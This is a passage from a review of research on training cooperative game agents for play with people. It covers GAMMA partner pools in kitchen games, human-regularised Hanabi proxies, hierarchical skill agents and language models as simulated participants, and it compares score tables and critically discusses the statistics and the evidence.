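This shift changes the centre of the range but not its width. Keeping the width helps when there are few human recordings, because the model still produces partners unlike anyone in them. However, the average style may not match any real person's. If people who go clockwise have a style number of 1 and those who go anticlockwise have −1, the average is 0, and many simulated partners will have style numbers near 0, which no real person has.

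The researchers tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a more complex version of it in which players could also make tomato soup and could ruin a pot by mixing recipes. The table shows average scores. CoMeDi and MEP are two other ways to create varied pools. CoMeDi looks for partners whose strategies clash, and MEP rewards partners for varied behaviour.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, without GAMMA | Counter Circuit, with GAMMA | Complex kitchen, without GAMMA | Complex kitchen, with GAMMA |
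|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi pool | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP pool | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP pool, shifted towards human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA improved the average in seven of eight comparisons. The gain with the MEP pool in Counter Circuit could be due to chance (p = 0.64), as could the loss with human recordings in the complex kitchen (p = 0.07). Some of the other p-values are as low as 10⁻⁶⁹, which is hard to reconcile with 80 people each playing a few short games, so the moderately small p-values deserve some caution too.

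GAMMA can blend the styles in its recordings, but it can't be expected to produce a strategy that none of them contain. In the complex kitchen, neither the CoMeDi partners nor the GAMMA model trained on them learned to use tomatoes, and the agents trained with either did badly with people.

### Whether human data is still worth collecting

These results seem to contradict the earlier argument for training without human data. Strouse found that a Fictitious Co-Play agent did better with people than an agent trained with a clone. In the GAMMA study, the agent trained with a clone scored about twice as high as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in Counter Circuit (54 against 26) and two and a half times as high in the complex kitchen (85 against 34).

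The GAMMA study used about three times as many steps of human play for Counter Circuit as the other study, and its Fictitious Co-Play pool had 24 partners instead of 96. Both differences favour the clone. Neither study varied only the amount of human data, so they can't show how much of the reversal comes from the data and how much from the pool or the training.

The case for collecting human data is strongest in the complex kitchen, where the agent trained with a clone beat all three agents trained directly with simulated pools. When there are several recipes, a pool can miss a strategy that people use, and recordings of human play show which strategies it has to include. The researchers collected only 38 short games for this kitchen, less than an hour of play at five steps a second.

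However, a better simulated pool can make up much of the difference. With GAMMA and the MEP pool, an agent that used no human data scored 88 in the complex kitchen, about the same as the clone-trained agent's 85. Shifting the partners towards human play raised the score to 93 in the complex kitchen and from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit. Judging by the published standard errors, the gain in Counter Circuit is about 2.8 times its standard error, but the gain in the complex kitchen is about 1.2 times and could easily be chance. In the complex kitchen, the shifted agent also wasn't significantly better than the clone-trained agent (p = 0.43).

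A small amount of human data can also reduce performance if the model relies on it too much. In an earlier round of tests with people, adjusting the whole GAMMA model to fit the human games gave a score of 34 in the complex kitchen, while adjusting only the part that predicts moves gave 104. The researchers think the fully adjusted model fitted a handful of recordings too closely, and they later reduced the problem by penalising large changes to the original model.

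### Human-like partners for Hanabi

Simulated people can also replace some of the test partners. For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built four simulated players, called human proxies, two each for two-player and three-player Hanabi. They began with the fragile clones described earlier. Teams of three clones scored zero in 66% to 76% of games.

To make the clones more reliable, the researchers let them practise with copies of themselves but penalised them for moving away from human play. The training minimised:

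(1 − λ) × game loss + λ × difference from the clone

The game loss is lower when the program plays better, and λ sets how strongly the program must keep to the clone's habits. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the bound on errors in reward inference. It averages the difference between two sets of probabilities, giving most weight to the moves the clone makes often.

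Suppose a clone blunders in 1% of cases and practice reduces this to 0.1%. The penalty is then about 0.014. If the clone instead chooses each of two hints equally often, and practice makes it choose one of them 95% of the time, the penalty is about 0.83, nearly 60 times as large. Practice can therefore remove rare mistakes with little penalty, but it tends to leave common habits in place.

The results fit this explanation. The proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games and still predicted human moves fairly well. In two-player games, their most likely move matched the person's 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points below the original clones' rate. They also gave hints about as often as people did. Their average self-play scores in two-player games were 22.6 and 23.0, close to the average of 23.4 in the released human games.

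But the rare mistakes that this training removes are part of how people play. An agent may do well with these proxies yet be unable to recover from a partner's unusual blunder. The released human games are not a good standard for this either, because no two-player game among them scored below 13. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test of the proxies would be to have people play with them, which the team had not yet done.

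The challenge does give some idea of what human data is worth. The table shows average scores with the proxies.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 or 1,221 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Best response to a clone | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |
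| Clone alone | 1,858 or 1,221 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Human-regularised practice | 1,858 or 1,221 | 12.8 | 14.0 |

Off-Belief Learning trains agents not to read arbitrary conventions into each other's moves. It did better than every method that used only the small released dataset, so human data isn't always necessary, even in a game full of conventions. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse, although it trained with a pool of 144 partners. The researchers trained it only once because of the cost, so another run might have given a different score.

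More human data helped a great deal, especially in three-player games, where the score of the best response to a clone rose from 11.9 to 18.8. Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because the proxies came from the same full collection of games. An agent trained on that collection had therefore practised with partners very like those in the test, and it might gain less with people who learned Hanabi elsewhere.

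### Newer methods and their tests with people

Some newer methods keep the simulated pool but change how the agent responds to it. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) divides the agent into two levels. The upper level chooses one of five or six skills based on how the game develops, and the lower level carries it out. An extra reward makes the lower level act differently for each skill.

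The agent trained with 16 self-play partners and their earlier versions, and it never saw human play. Paired with a clone of human players, it scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all five standard kitchens, for example 149 against 119 in Cramped Room. In a test with 24 people, the researchers compared it only with HiPT, an older two-level agent. The new agent's average score was 30% to 75% higher, depending on the kitchen. The study doesn't show whether people would do better with the new agent than with Fictitious Co-Play.

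*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a different extra reward. This reward encourages each skill to produce similar situations with different partners, and different skills to produce clearly different situations. The paper reports a test with 19 people, again with HiPT as the only comparison.

| Kitchen | HiPT, both studies | First method, 24 people | Second method, 19 people |
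|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 | 118.18 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 | 198.18 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 | 62.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 | 35.0 |

The two papers report the same average scores for people, to the nearest point, in all five kitchens, although their methods and numbers of participants differ. Two separate studies would be very unlikely to match this closely by chance, and neither paper explains the match. Until the researchers explain it, the two tests shouldn't count as independent evidence that people cooperate better with this kind of agent.

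Other work from 2026, including the study by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, compared more agents with people. These tests are still short and use kitchen games, so their results apply more to a first meeting with an agent than to weeks of working with one.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Language models learn from a large amount of human writing, so they might be able to imitate people in tasks for which nobody has recorded human play. A researcher could ask a model to act as a beginner, an impatient cook or someone who dislikes onions, but the available tests suggest that it often won't behave like such a person.

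Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player can speed up or slow down, but loses points for doing so. Crossing first earns 50 points, and a collision carries a heavy penalty for both players. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people. They then picked 6,924 moments from these games and had five language models choose what one of the players would do next.

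Another program, trained on the human games, estimated how likely each choice was to lead to a collision or let the player cross first. The table compares the models with the people they replaced.

| Language model | Risk of collision | Chance of crossing first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick | Higher | No higher |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher | Higher |
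| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower | Lower |

The models' biases differed, so researchers could not correct for them by measuring and subtracting a single bias. An agent trained with GPT-5.4-Mini as its partner might learn that people usually give way, while one trained with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite might learn to expect people to push ahead more often. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions before acting did not significantly improve safety, and telling them to avoid risk made them too cautious.

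Yang and colleagues then compared successful and unsuccessful human games and turned the differences into three instructions: make the outcome predictable, take the role that complements the other player's, and respect whoever has the advantage in speed or position. With these instructions, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama crossed first about as often as people did, with a lower collision risk.

Colliding less often than people do is a success for a cooperative agent, but a simulated participant should collide as often as they do. An agent that practises only with unusually considerate partners may be unprepared for less considerate ones. The instructions also came from thousands of recorded human games, so using language models didn't remove the need for human participants.

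The researchers then trained small, fast policies from the instructed models and had people play with them live. The policy with the social norms earned nearly four times the total score of the baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people did. This is good evidence that language models can help build agents that people coordinate with, but the experiment didn't test whether the models can stand in for people during training.

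The Hanabi challenge is a weaker test because it used a language model as the agent, not as the simulated person. In two-player games with the proxies, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.4 points when given only a description of the game. Adding an explanation of the human players' conventions raised this to 9.9, but more than half of the games still ended with a score of zero. In three-player games, it averaged 14.6 with the explanation, slightly ahead of every method limited to the small human dataset. Dizdarević and colleagues ran only 100 games with DeepSeek-R1 instead of the usual 1,000.

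DeepSeek-R1 is now an old model, and most of the five models in the crossing game were smaller, faster versions. The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Chirra and colleagues coordinated far better with one another than conventional self-play agents did. But a realistic stand-in for a person would need to hesitate, misread hints and stick to bad routes as often as people do, and a stronger model may be less likely to make those errors.

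Speed is another obstacle. If a language model took one second to choose each move, 100 million training steps would take more than three years of computing time, although many games could run at once. A language model could instead write simulated partners as ordinary programs, or a smaller network could learn to copy its choices, as in the crossing game. Neither the crossing study nor the Hanabi challenge trained an agent with language models as its partners. To test this approach, researchers could train one agent with such partners and another with a pool like GAMMA's, then compare how well each plays with people whose data wasn't used to build either.
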